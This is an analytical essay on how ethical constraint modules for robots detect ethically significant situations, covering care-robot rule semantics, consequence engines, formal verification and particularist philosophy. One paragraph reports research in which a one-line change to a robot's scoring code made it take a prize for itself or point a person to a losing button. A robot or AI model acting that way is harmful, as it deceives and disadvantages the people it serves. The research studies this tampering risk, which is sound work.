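Most people would probably take this to mean that the robot alerts the nurse whenever the exercises have hurt a resting patient, but the software interprets "unless" differently.

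The interpretation comes from Troquard and colleagues. They take "A unless B" to mean only that A holds if B doesn't. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" leaves open whether she joins remotely from Rome. The words "in which case" then settle what happens if B is true. When a rule has several exceptions, they treat each one as an exception to the exception before it. Write C₀ for the opening condition, C₁ to C₃ for the conditions of the exceptions, and O₀ to O₃ for the corresponding obligations. S2 then becomes:

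- C₀ ∧ ¬C₁ → O₀
- C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ ¬C₂ → O₁
- C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ ¬C₃ → O₂
- C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ C₃ → O₃

The nurse's visit is O₃, and it requires all four conditions. A patient who has done every repetition makes C₁ false. The first line then applies, and the robot never gets as far as considering C₃. Here is what happens to a resting patient who does have physical problems:

| Did all the repetitions? | Already encouraged? | What the robot does |
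| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | Shows the next exercise |
| Yes | Yes | Shows the next exercise |
| No | No | Encourages the patient |
| No | Yes | Suspends the session and alerts the nurse |

For example, a patient stops halfway through a set of knee bends. The robot encourages her, she finishes the set, and her knee starts to hurt as she sits down. That puts her in the second row. After a minute, the robot shows her the next exercise. This meets its obligation under S2, and if no other rule applies, the system counts as ethics-respectful.

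In the home-care robot example, no statement about the patient's pain reached the rule layer. Here the statement "the patient has physical problems" may be true, correctly detected and available to the rules, but it still makes no difference, so better sensors wouldn't help this patient.

De Sanctis and colleagues nested the exceptions on purpose, so that the robot would respond in proportion and distinguish a patient who lacks motivation from one with a physical problem before interrupting the session. This is reasonable for a patient who stops early, who may need only encouragement, but it doesn't justify ignoring an injury in a patient who has finished.

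They also acknowledge that the robot's ordinary mission logic (the base controller, in the terms used here) should handle severe physical problems, outside the SLEEC rules. This is defensible, because a robot that works with patients should respond to a collapse even without an ethics module. But the module then relies on the base controller in the cases where a miss would do the most harm. Somebody also has to decide which problems are severe, and both systems may miss the patient with the sore knee. Designers would also need to check that an order to show the next exercise can't override a call for help, since tasks from the module take precedence over those the robot has already planned.

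Another interpretation of "unless" would get the nurse to her. In Calinescu and colleagues' version of SLEEC rules, one true exception is enough to override the default, and if several are true, the outermost one applies, so a physical problem always takes priority over the number of repetitions. Troquard and colleagues mention in a footnote that the exceptions could be bracketed differently.

Under the curtains rule, both interpretations of "unless" lead to the same behavior. If a dressed user is highly distressed and asks the robot to open the curtains, it opens them either way, though one interpretation makes this the default and the other makes it a result of the last exception. A team could therefore test the rule thoroughly without finding out that its members understood "unless" differently.

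Switching every rule to the other interpretation wouldn't be a good solution, because some exceptions do depend on earlier ones. In the rule for starting a session, the robot closes the door if the patient cares about privacy, and asks permission to keep it open if the room is too warm. The robot doesn't need to ask a patient who doesn't mind an open door. The designers have to decide for each exception whether it should depend on the ones before it.

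### What the 750 test cases measured

De Sanctis and colleagues tested the system on 750 cases they generated. Each case had random values for the conditions in the nine rules and a list of the obligations that should follow from those values under the formal semantics. The system produced the expected obligations in all 750. The robot received an obligation an average of 76.1 milliseconds after the simulated change in conditions, and the longest delay was no more than 104 milliseconds.

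A delay of a tenth of a second is no problem for a robot that guides exercises. The team also tried 110 artificial rule sets, with up to 60 rules and 20 clauses per rule. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses, but they found the delay negligible for rule sets as small as those in the literature. Speed is therefore unlikely to be what stops designers from writing longer lists.

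The perfect score is good evidence that the software applies its rules correctly to the facts it receives. This matters because an error in translating nine rules with nested exceptions into code would be easy to make and hard to spot. But a program running on a small wheeled robot supplied those facts in place of a care robot's perception, telling the system whether a patient was exercising or had physical problems. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this setup so that the robot's own perception wouldn't interfere with the simulated conditions.

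The test therefore doesn't show how often a real robot would get a condition wrong. Some conditions should be easy to detect, such as whether it is mealtime. Whether a patient's discomfort results from the exercises is much harder to establish, and a condition such as "particularly distressed" requires a judgment as well as a measurement. The team demonstrated S2 on a real humanoid robot called ARI, which displayed an exercise and asked the user how to proceed. This showed that the robot could carry out the obligations, but the team reported no error rates for detecting the conditions.

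The 750 cases also could not reveal a bad rule, because the expected answers came from the rules themselves. If a case described a patient with a sore knee who had finished her repetitions, the expected answer was to show the next exercise, and the system passed by showing it.

The published table of rules seems to contain a real example of the problem. In the rule for starting a session, the robot asks permission to keep the door open in a warm room, "unless permission was not asked", in which case it does nothing. Read literally, this rule means the robot asks only if it has already asked. This is probably a misprint, since De Sanctis and colleagues elsewhere describe the robot as asking before it acts. But if the same mistake had been in both the software and the expected answers, the score would still have been 750 out of 750.

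The evidence that the list is complete comes from interviews with four experts, all of whom had published research on SLEEC rules and worked in fields related to computer science. This is a much narrower group than the users, carers and lawyers whom Townsend and colleagues recommend consulting. The interviewers asked about each rule, then asked whether any were missing. One expert's suggestions led to the rule about tired patients, another proposed splitting the rule about the door, and the last suggested only minor adjustments. The interviews improved the list, but four people with similar expertise may well overlook the same things. A nurse, for example, might have asked about the glucose readings.

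De Sanctis and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They list as a threat to validity that the rules may miss some ethically relevant situations in the scenario, which could let the system enter the ethics-disregarding region. They say they reduced this risk by following Townsend and colleagues' method and interviewing the experts. They also note that a controlled environment and a single deployment strategy may limit how far the results generalise. They do not discuss errors in the robot's perception as a separate threat.

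## Checking predicted harm: simulation before acting

A module can predict what each of a robot's options would do to people, score the predictions for harm and steer the robot to the option with the least predicted harm. Unlike the designers of the care robots, its designers don't have to list the situations that call for a check, because the module checks all the time, but they still have to decide what counts as harm.

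Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an ethical robot*, built a module of this kind and called it a consequence engine. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, had been thinking about a person about to walk into a hole in the pavement. A bystander will probably intervene, and Winfield (2025) explains in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* that she can do so partly because she can predict what will happen. Engineers already used simulators to predict what robots would do, trying out code in them before running it on a real machine. Winfield's team gave a robot a simulator it could use while moving.

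### Scoring every move

The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller. For each action the robot could take next, it simulates the robot taking that action and the nearby humans continuing on their way. It then gives each of them a danger score, where 0 is safe, 4 is a low-speed collision and 10 is a fall into the hole. The paper's example has a human walking towards a hole and a robot with four options:

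| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses the action safest for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action least dangerous to the human. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her, which is bad for both of them but better than letting her fall.

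The engine scores standing still as one of the robot's possible actions, so unlike the home-care robot's module, it counts failing to help as a choice with consequences. Winfield and colleagues compare their rule to Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm "through inaction".

### One rescue, then two

The team tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots. Robot A had the engine, and robot H stood in for a human. H couldn't sense the hole, a virtual square 60 centimetres wide, and drove towards it unless an obstacle made it turn. A could therefore rescue H by getting in its way.

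In the first trial, A was alone and avoided the hole every time. In the second, A left its path to intercept H and saved H in every run. The third trial added another stand-in, H2, which started at the same distance from the hole as H. Over 33 runs, A saved at least one of the two about 58 per cent of the time and both 9 per cent of the time. It saved neither in about 14 runs.

A often failed because it kept switching between H and H2. It recalculated its scores every half second and kept no memory of its last choice. Winfield describes a run in which A could easily have reached H2 but switched back and forth until both had fallen in. Even the successes were partly luck, since small differences in starting positions and times sometimes led A to detect one robot's danger before the other's. The team could have added a rule for breaking ties but chose not to, because they thought such a rule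 should be based on ethics rather than engineering.

A had detected that both robots were in danger but had no way to decide between them, so better detection wouldn't have helped.

The trials are weaker evidence about detection outside the laboratory. The team had programmed the arena into the simulator, and an overhead tracking system supplied A with the other robots' positions and headings. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that A couldn't respond to changes in its environment. If a second hole had opened during a run, the engine would have scored driving into it as safe.

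Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) tested the same idea with humanoid NAO robots in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*. In four experiments, the robot kept itself safe when nobody else was at risk, obeyed an order to go somewhere dangerous, stopped the "human" from reaching a dangerous place, and did so even when it had orders to go elsewhere. This version changed course only if the best option beat the next best by a set margin, which reduced pointless switching. None of the experiments put two humans at risk.

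In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), Vanderelst and Winfield showed that a robot's ethical behaviour depends largely on how it scores the outcomes it predicts. Their robot helped a "human" choose the winning one of two buttons. Changing a single line of the scoring code made the robot take the prize for itself, and another change to that line made it point the human to the losing button. The robot predicted the human's behaviour in the same way each time. The researchers concluded that the risk of tampering raises serious doubts about building ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars. In 2025, Winfield wrote that there were still no ethical robots in real-world use and probably wouldn't be for some years.

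### What the 2015 proof covers

A few dozen runs can't show that an engine always follows its priorities. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) used model checking, in which software explores every possible run of a program to check whether a stated property always holds. They rewrote the engine for this purpose and replaced the arena with a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. At each step, two humans each had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole, and the robot could move to any square.

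The checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It couldn't prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because the second human fell in with a probability of about 72 per cent, although the first never did. The robot's opening move took it to a far corner, which put the hole between it and the second human. The team did prove that if the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, the human doesn't fall in.

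They then checked the engine without any grid or simulator. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four predicted outcomes: the human falls into the hole, the robot falls in, the human collides with something, or the robot collides with something. The checker covered all 65,536 (2¹⁶) possible sets of predictions. It proved that the engine selects an action predicted to end with the human in the hole only if every other action is predicted to end the same way.

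In the notation used earlier, this proof covers the rule layer R for every possible set of statements s, but it doesn't cover E, which here is the simulator. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a woman will stop at the edge, the engine will let her fall, and its choice will still satisfy the proof. The proof is useful nonetheless, because it rules out a class of mistakes that trials with real robots could easily miss.

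Dennis and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their engine judges an outcome equally bad in all contexts, which they expect to be too simple for a home robot that must weigh privacy against a duty to report. It also considers one action at a time, so it can't avoid a harmless step that will leave it with only bad options. Finally, its priorities come from outside the engine. Designers might set these by asking the people affected about their values, but Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, argue that this isn't enough to guarantee that a system is correct.

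### Whether scoring does away with triggers

The consequence engine needs no trigger to start checking, but the score contains a similar condition. In the 2014 robots, the part of the score that drew A towards somebody in danger stayed at zero until the simulation predicted danger.

The NAO version rates the human's safety from 0 to 1 by how far they end up from the dangerous place in the simulation. If the rating is above 0.75, the robot's choice depends only on its own safety and whether it is following orders. Otherwise, it depends only on the human's safety. With the published settings, the rating reaches 0.75 at about 36 centimetres. Vanderelst and Winfield say they picked the settings arbitrarily and that others gave similar results. That is fine for a demonstration, but the designer of a real robot would have to justify the settings.

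This threshold still improves on a condition such as "the patient is yelling". Because it applies to a predicted outcome, it covers every way somebody might reach the danger, including ways the designers never imagined, but only for dangers that the simulator includes.

A robot also can't score every action. The 2014 simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so half a second of computing gave the robot 300 seconds of simulation. The team simulated each action ten seconds ahead, so the robot could test about 30 actions in that half second. Harm that would occur after the ten seconds didn't affect the score.

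The NAO robot scored at most five destinations, which its ordinary controller generated. Dennis and Fisher point out that the controller was therefore already using ethical considerations implicitly when it generated them. If the controller hadn't offered the option of blocking the human's path, the scoring could not have revealed the omission. In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis describes a later system that lets the ethical module generate its own alternatives.

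### Reasoning about ethics only in exceptional circumstances

Constant checking is wasteful if most of what a machine does is harmless. ETHAN, a system for unmanned aircraft that Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) presented in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, reasons about ethics only in exceptional circumstances. It assumes that the aircraft's normal operation is ethical, because engineers have tested or verified it beforehand.

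In those circumstances the aircraft may have to rely on a planner that generates new plans as needed, which is hard to verify. The planner therefore labels each plan with the ethical principles it would violate, and ETHAN chooses the least bad. A plan that violates a principle is worse than one that violates none. If two plans both violate principles, ETHAN ignores the violations they share and compares the most serious remaining violation in each. If those are equally serious, the plan with more violations is worse.

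In an example from Dennis, an aircraft can turn left, turn right or continue. Turning left would damage the aircraft and some airport equipment. If it turned right, it would be damaged and might hit people, and if it continued, it might collide with a manned aircraft. ETHAN turns left. Model checking showed that it always chose the least unethical plan available and, in another set of cases, that it landed on a road only when there was no field to land in. Like the proof about the consequence engine, these results assume that the labels are correct. If there were people to the left and the planner's labels omitted them, ETHAN would still turn left.

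Somebody also has to define "exceptional". ETHAN's policy makes the most sense where engineers can examine routine behaviour thoroughly. Aviation is a good candidate because aircraft already follow detailed rules of the air. But a flight can be routine for the aircraft and still matter a great deal to somebody on the ground. A drone that films a family's garden on its way to inspect a power line may be operating as planned. Similarly, the home-care robot could treat its failure to reach the supervisor as an ordinary network fault and follow the standard procedure of trying again later, while the patient is in severe pain.

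A definition of "exceptional" that depends on whether the machine's usual procedures still work will miss cases like these. The engineers would have to find them beforehand, when they decide that normal operation is ethical. Dennis lists how to get the information needed to start ethical reasoning as one of the open questions for such systems.

### Sharing out risk on the road

Driving is probably the best case for scoring every action, because ordinary manoeuvres shift risk from one person to another. A car overtaking a cyclist can pass close to her or swing out towards oncoming traffic. That choice affects who is more likely to get hurt, even though the situation is routine and the car may not break any rule.

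Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp designed a planner for self-driving cars in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023). For each path the car could take, the planner estimates the risk to each road user by multiplying the probability of a collision by the severity of the likely harm. It compares the paths using five principles: reduce total risk, give priority to whoever is worst off, treat people equally, take responsibility into account, and keep risks below an acceptable maximum. The team analysed the effects of these principles in 2,000 simulated scenarios.

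The principles can conflict even in a simple case. Suppose passing close gives the cyclist a risk of 4 units and the oncoming driver none, while swinging out gives each 2.5. The first path has the lower total, 4 against 5, but the second is better for the worst-off person. A planner that scores both paths will detect the conflict, but one that waits for an emergency may never detect it. The designers must still decide how much weight to give each principle.

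The planner's measure of harm is also narrow, because it covers only injury in a collision. It is sensible to minimise such injury, but a car might frighten a pedestrian by stopping inches from her, or record her entering an abortion clinic, without raising anyone's risk of a collision.

### Harms outside the simulation

Dennis and Fisher doubt that simulation can detect threats to autonomy, but they think it might sometimes detect threats to privacy, since a program could simulate how information spreads through a social network. They expect this approach to be inadequate within a family. Whether a daughter should learn of her father's diagnosis depends on what he wants and what she already suspects, so a model of information flow would need to include both.

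In *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, Amanda Sharkey (2017) questions more broadly how a robot could recognise harm at all, given that its actions might cause psychological trauma or physical harm that appears only much later. A robot teaching assistant, for example, might have to decide which children's behaviour deserves punishment. She also argues that Winfield's robots deal with one specific situation, that programmers set the robots' preferences in advance, and that work of this kind often concerns safety more than morality. In her view, the robots may be better described as implicit ethical agents, like Moor's cash machine, than as explicit ones.

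Her point about preset preferences seems less damaging than the others. Every constraint module gets its standards from somewhere, and a robot that reliably kept people out of holes would be useful whether or not we called it ethical. Winfield (2014) similarly says in *On internal models part 2* that even "minimally ethical" robots could be useful, and that he doesn't expect an ethicist to accept them as ethical in a formal sense. The difficulty of recognising harm is more serious because it limits what the robots could detect.

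Vanderelst and Winfield's partial answer is that a simulator could in principle predict people's internal states, including emotions, if it had a good enough model of the human. They admit that building the model may be the hardest part, but argue that it only has to match the robot's abilities and the area it works in. One of their examples is RIBA, a Japanese nursing robot. Researchers used a model of the body to estimate a patient's comfort while RIBA lifts her out of bed.

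Comfort during a lift depends largely on posture and pressure, so simulating it is promising, but trust is much harder to simulate. The NAO experiments did include one non-physical factor, an assumption that the human likes the robot to follow orders. This was scored as 1 for obeying, −1 for disobeying and 0 if there was no order. But the designers supplied those scores, and the simulation only worked out whether the robot would be obeying, so it couldn't have revealed that a patient resents being followed from room to room.

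For the home-care robot, a simulator might predict that one dose of painkiller will reduce the patient's pain within half an hour. To compare giving the dose with waiting for the supervisor, the module would need a score for pain and another for breaking the duty to consult. If its designers had scored only falls and collisions, the module would rate giving the dose and withholding it as equally safe.

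### Adding up small deviations

The engines described so far simulate a few seconds ahead, so they are poor at detecting harm that builds up slowly. In *Mechanical Conscience*, Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026) propose a module that keeps a running total over a whole course of behaviour.

Each norm i has a function φᵢ, which is zero or positive when the system satisfies the norm and negative when it violates it. The deviation at time t adds up the violations, with a weight αᵢ for the importance of each norm:

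Dₜ = Σᵢ αᵢ · max(0, −φᵢ)

The module changes the base controller's action as little as it can while reducing this deviation. It also adds the deviations together over time, multiplying each by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 raised to the power t:

G = Σₜ γᵗ · Dₜ

Batzorig and colleagues call G "mechanical guilt", a term close to the one Arkin's laboratory used for its drone. They intend G as a signal that human overseers can audit while the system runs.

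A running total could reveal a robot that is slightly too rough with a patient every day. It would miss harm that builds up from steps that each satisfy every norm, because Dₜ is zero at every step and so the total is zero too. A drone that followed a family for six hours would accumulate no guilt if the norms only limited how close it could fly. The designers could add a norm limiting how long it may follow anyone, since the functions can take context into account, but they would have to anticipate that harm. The discount is also a problem when γ is below 1, because the same violation adds less to the total the later it happens.

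The framework has been tested only in small simulations. In the main test, four agents moved towards random goals in a shared space, and the team counted how often two of them came too close. Without the module, this happened in 18.7 per cent of time steps. Norms for each agent's own behaviour reduced this only to 17.9 per cent. Adding norms about the distance between pairs of agents cut it to 3.1 per cent, and a further penalty for deadlock cut it to 2.4 per cent. The share of tasks completed fell from 96.4 to 91.5 per cent.

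The figures come from 200 simulated episodes. Batzorig and colleagues haven't tested the module on physical robots or compared it with rival methods, both of which they list as future work. They also acknowledge that the framework assumes people can specify the norms in advance. This assumption matters in their own results, where near-collisions became rare only after the team added a norm against them.

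## Why a written list of triggers misses cases

The drone's governor, the care robots' rules and the consequence engine all depend on conditions that people wrote beforehand, and each of them overlooks things its designers left out. This might only show that they are early prototypes. But there is a general argument that better engineering won't solve the problem:

1. A detector picks out ethically significant situations either by fixed non-ethical criteria, such as a sound level or a position on a map, or by ethical judgment.
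2. Fixed non-ethical criteria miss ethically significant situations, unless they are so broad that they flag nearly everything.
3. A module that uses ethical judgment to detect such situations is itself an ethical reasoner.
4. So no constraint module can both detect ethically significant situations reliably and be free of ethical reasoning.

"Reliably" here means with few misses and few false alarms. The second premise needs its "unless" clause because a module that flags every action misses nothing.

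The conclusion follows only if the second premise means that lists miss so many cases, or such serious ones, that the module isn't good enough for its job. The premise could also mean just that any list will miss at least one case. That is almost certainly true, but it needn't worry a designer much, since people install smoke alarms even though the alarms miss some fires. The third premise depends on what counts as ethical reasoning, which is a separate question.

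### Situations the designers didn't foresee

Scheutz supports the second premise by arguing that the world is "open". New things and events keep turning up that a robot's designers couldn't have anticipated, and people use robots in ways nobody imagined. The designers' precautions work in the cases they considered, but elsewhere the robot may hurt somebody without detecting it.

In one of his examples, a cat jumps onto a stopped robot vacuum cleaner. When the robot starts moving again, the frightened cat leaps off and sprains its ankle. The robot may have had good sensors for walls and stairs, but none of its trigger conditions covered an animal riding on it.

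In another case, a warehouse worker is about to dash past a delivery robot. The robot's obstacle avoidance detects the worker and stops the robot suddenly, and the worker runs into it. This is a different kind of failure because the trigger worked as designed, and a count of successful detections would include it. The robot detected that a person was nearby, but not that stopping would put the person in danger.

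Scheutz describes these examples as "hypothetical, but not unlikely". They show how a list can fail, but not how often it would. The vacuum cleaner's mistake also looks easy to fix. If it beeped and waited before setting off with an unexpected weight on top, cats, toddlers and anything else up there would have a chance to get off. The designers wouldn't have to anticipate each case separately. Unforeseen situations are therefore a bigger problem for narrow conditions than for broad ones.

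The problems in some of his other examples are harder to fix. In one, a factory robot misunderstands its instructor, who gets angry, and the anger in the instructor's voice makes the robot's speech recognition worse. A module that used the same speech recognition to detect complaints would work worst when the person was most upset. In another, a patient gradually becomes attached to a care robot that can't return the feeling. There may be no single event that a trigger could detect, because each day is much like the one before.

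Scheutz also doubts that designers can keep patching their rules. Suppose a robot's rule is to do A in situation S, and A turns out to be wrong. The designers forbid A in S. The robot might then do nothing, which could also be wrong, so they forbid that too. In some situations they may end up forbidding every option. Scheutz is discussing how robots choose actions, and he sets aside how a robot would perceive that a situation is morally charged. But each patch has no effect unless the robot can recognise S.

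### Whether moral knowledge can be written down

McDowell (1979) argues in *Virtue and Reason* that we misunderstand moral knowledge if we think people unconsciously follow rules when they notice that something is ethically at stake. If people did follow such rules, a sufficiently patient team might be able to write them down.

McDowell describes a kind person as someone with a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, which he compares to perception. In the terms used here, a kind person is a good detector. He thinks that no reasonably adult moral outlook could be written as a set of general principles to apply to the facts. However carefully someone wrote the principles, there would be cases in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong".

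He offers less proof of this than one might expect. He cites Aristotle's view that the best generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part, and says the alternative should seem implausible to anyone without a prejudice in its favour. Most of his argument attacks that prejudice, the idea that people can't judge consistently unless a formula guides them.

The attack uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learning to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, but after 1000 he continues with 1004, 1008. Everything he wrote up to 1000 was compatible with continuing this way. McDowell concludes that even when there is a formula, our confidence that somebody will apply it as we do rests on a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing. If arithmetic depends on that shared sense, we have no reason to think moral judgment is arbitrary just because it does too. This removes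 an objection to McDowell's view, but it doesn't show that nobody could write the code.

McDowell's account of what people notice bears more directly on constraint modules. Somebody is about to go to a party when she learns that a friend is in trouble and would welcome comfort. Either the party or the friend's trouble could move her to act. If she is a good friend, the trouble stands out to her, and she misses the party. McDowell calls this the perception of salience. He thinks nobody can rank such concerns in advance for every situation.

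### The cardigan on the chair

Suppose the home-care robot's constraint module has a reasonable list of triggers. It runs a check before the robot gives medication, shares medical data or opens the curtains while the patient is undressed, and also if the patient falls, objects or shows distress.

One afternoon, while the patient is asleep, the robot collects the laundry. Its routine is to wash clothes that have been out for a week, and a cardigan has been hanging on the bedroom chair that long. The cardigan belonged to the patient's husband, who has just died, and it still smells of him. None of the listed conditions holds, so the robot washes it. A human carer who knew about the husband would probably have left it alone or asked.

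The designers could add a condition about the belongings of people who have died. But to free up space, the robot might still delete an old voicemail from a daughter who has moved abroad. They could have the robot ask before it washes or deletes anything. This would protect both the belongings and the voicemail, but the patient would also have to answer questions about ordinary things like tea towels. Or they could tell the robot to ask before it destroys anything the patient treasures. This is probably the rule they want, but no sensor detects whether a person treasures something.

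The example fits McDowell's account well, because the carer doesn't need a rule about cardigans to see what matters. But his main conclusion is about deciding what to do, whereas a detector only has to notice that something is at stake. Someone might be able to list everything relevant to a decision even if nobody could write rules for making it correctly. In McDowell's account, the virtuous person starts from all the facts that could engage a proper concern and then sees one of them as salient. A module that could list those facts and pass them to a human would be doing its job.

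The second premise depends on the relevant facts themselves being hard to list, and the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's work gives a reason to think they are. Dancy is a leading defender of particularism, the view that moral judgment doesn't depend on general principles. Bakhurst (2022), in *Categorical Moral Requirements*, also discusses a "particularist ethos" in McDowell. Dancy argues that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one situation may count against it in another, or not count at all. For example, the fact that washing will make a garment smell fresh is normally a reason to wash it, but it is the reason not to wash the husband's cardigan.

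Not all changes of this kind cause misses. Suppose the patient is crying over old photographs and wants to be left alone. Her distress would usually be a reason for the robot to offer company, but here it is a reason to stay away. Distress is on the list, so the module still flags it as ethically significant, though the robot may then respond in the wrong way.

Context can also stop a feature from counting as a reason. McDowell says that for a courageous person, danger may be "silenced", so that it gives them no reason to run away, not even an outweighed one. A detector that flags danger would then raise a false alarm.

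A written list of triggers misses a case when a feature that usually has no moral importance, such as the smell of a cardigan, becomes morally important. If Dancy is right, we can't say in advance which features might do this, so a list of the usual ones will always be incomplete.

### Whether a short list of duties is enough

A good reply is that the smell matters because losing it would hurt the widow, and hurting people always counts against an action. The unusual feature is important only because of a familiar one, and there may be few familiar ones.

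Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, gives such a list. He calls its members prima facie duties, meaning considerations that would settle what we ought to do if nothing else of moral importance were involved. If somebody has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by not going, the duty to keep the promise gives way to the duty to help. His list has seven entries:

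- fidelity, which includes keeping promises and not lying
- reparation for one's own wrongful acts
- gratitude for what others have done
- justice in how happiness is distributed
- beneficence, or making others better off
- self-improvement
- non-maleficence, or not injuring others

Ross has no formula for weighing these duties against each other. A person has to study the situation and form "the considered opinion (it is never more)" that one duty is more pressing than the rest. He therefore agrees with McDowell that moral decisions need judgment, but he thinks the considerations fall under a few headings. If he is right, a module might only have to recognise when one of the seven duties is at stake.

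Ross's list of seven headings covers the cardigan, the voicemail and the vacuum cleaner's cat, all under non-maleficence. He doesn't claim that the list is complete, and later work on robots has added to it, for example with respect for a patient's autonomy. Still, it is hard to think of an ethically significant situation that is unrelated to all seven.

Ross's duties would make poor triggers. He suggests that more than one of them perhaps always applies. The duty of beneficence, for example, rests on "the mere fact" that there are others whose condition we could improve. This is true whenever a robot is near anyone, so a module that checked for it would flag every such situation.

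Some duties are also easier for a machine to detect than others. Explicit promises are fairly easy. If the robot has told the patient that it will wake her at seven, the module can find this in a log. Injury is much harder to detect because the module has to predict the effects of an action. To apply non-maleficence to the cardigan, it has to work out that washing it would hurt the patient, which the original list missed.

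A list of triggers can be short and nearly complete if it uses words like "injury" and "justice", but then something has to judge whether those words apply. A list limited to conditions that a sensor can check misses cases. Some of McDowell's critics argue that moral requirements might be codifiable, because his conclusion that they are not depends on his particular conception of virtue. Even if the critics are right, a code would help a constraint module only if a machine could check whether its terms apply.

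### Learning a principle from ethicists' verdicts

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, adopted Ross's approach and tried to work out how to weigh the duties against each other. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that derives a principle from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases.

An ethicist enters a case with two possible actions, names the features that matter, and scores each action on each feature. A positive score means the action satisfies the corresponding duty, and a negative score means the action violates it. The ethicist then says which action is better.

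Their main example is a car that can take over from its driver. The numbers below are for preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy, in that order.

| Case | Take control | Leave the driver in control | Better action | Better minus worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The driver changes to a clear lane to avoid an object | (1, −1, −1) | (1, −1, 1) | Leave the driver in control | (0, 0, 2) |
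| The driver drifts in and out of lane with nothing ahead | (1, 1, −1) | (1, −1, 1) | Take control | (0, 2, −2) |

The program reverses the signs in the last column to get examples that the principle must reject. It starts with a principle that accepts everything, and raises the minimum required for each difference until the principle rejects all the reversed cases. If this also excludes a genuine case, the program adds an alternative clause to cover it. After these two cases, it has learned that one action is better than another if:

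(Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1) or Δlane ≥ 1

Here Δ is the first action's number minus the second's. In effect, the car leaves the driver in control unless taking over would do more to keep the car in its lane.

In a third case, the driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital. The ethicist decides that the speed limit and the prevention of imminent harm are relevant. The program has no way to represent either, so it adds them as new features.

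GenEth can also reveal that a feature is missing. If two cases have the same numbers but the ethicist gives opposite verdicts, the program detects a contradiction. Either one verdict is wrong or the cases differ in a way the numbers don't capture, and the ethicist has to find the difference. For instance, washing the husband's cardigan and washing the patient's own might look identical until somebody entered both. This is an advantage over SLEEC enforcement, where De Sanctis and colleagues assume that the rule set is complete. But somebody still has to think of the husband's cardigan first and recognize that it needs a different verdict.

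The ethicists therefore supply the features, the numbers and the verdicts, and the program learns how to combine them. The Andersons tested the results by giving five ethicists 28 dilemmas about reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists' answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 cases, or about 88 per cent, and most of the ethicists matched it on every dilemma.

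This is encouraging, but one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without that ethicist, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or about 85 per cent. The program had also learned from about 60 per cent of the dilemmas. The other ethicists' answers to those show that they share the verdicts it learned, but not that it can handle new cases. And since every question described a dilemma, the test didn't measure whether the program could recognise one.

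A working robot needs a source for its feature values. The Andersons put a learned principle into a humanoid NAO robot that reminded patients to take their medication. According to their Scientific American article *Robot Be Good*, an overseer (typically a doctor) told the robot when each dose was due, how much harm could come from missing it, how much good could come from taking it, and how long each effect would take. The robot used this information to calculate when to remind the patient and when to notify the overseer. It didn't have to detect harm, because the overseer had already estimated it.

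The driving example uses cruder evidence. The car detects a trip to hospital from the destination set by the driver. A nurse late for a hospital shift would meet the same condition, but a driver who knew the way and hadn't used the navigation system would not, even with a badly injured passenger.

People also decide which of the robot's actions the principle applies to. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, say that designers must identify the ethically significant actions, those likely to have a non-trivial ethical impact. The robot uses its principle to choose among these actions, then carries out its choice in smaller steps that the designers don't consider ethically significant in themselves. If doing the laundry were one of these actions, picking up the cardigan would be one of the smaller steps.

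### Keeping the robot where a list is enough

A designer can also leave the list as it is and restrict where the robot works. The Andersons point out in Scientific American that machines usually have specific, limited jobs, and that it is easier to set ethical rules for one such job than for human life in general. They add that machines shouldn't make autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree about what is permissible.

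This works well when something physical enforces the restriction. If a warehouse keeps its delivery robots behind a fence, no worker can dash past one. The fence doesn't have to detect anything, and few kinds of things happen behind it, so a short list may cover nearly all of them. Physical separation is much harder for a robot vacuum, which cleans the home a family lives in.

A narrow job also doesn't guarantee a narrow range of situations. Suppose a patient collapses in front of a hospital robot that only carries linen along one corridor. The robot is still within its mapped operating domain, and it might treat her as an obstacle and drive around her. Its designers could exclude emergencies from the domain, but the robot would then need to detect emergencies to determine that it had left the domain. A machine can easily check limits on place, speed or time of day, but to check a limit defined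 in ethical terms, it would have to detect ethically significant situations, which is the original problem.

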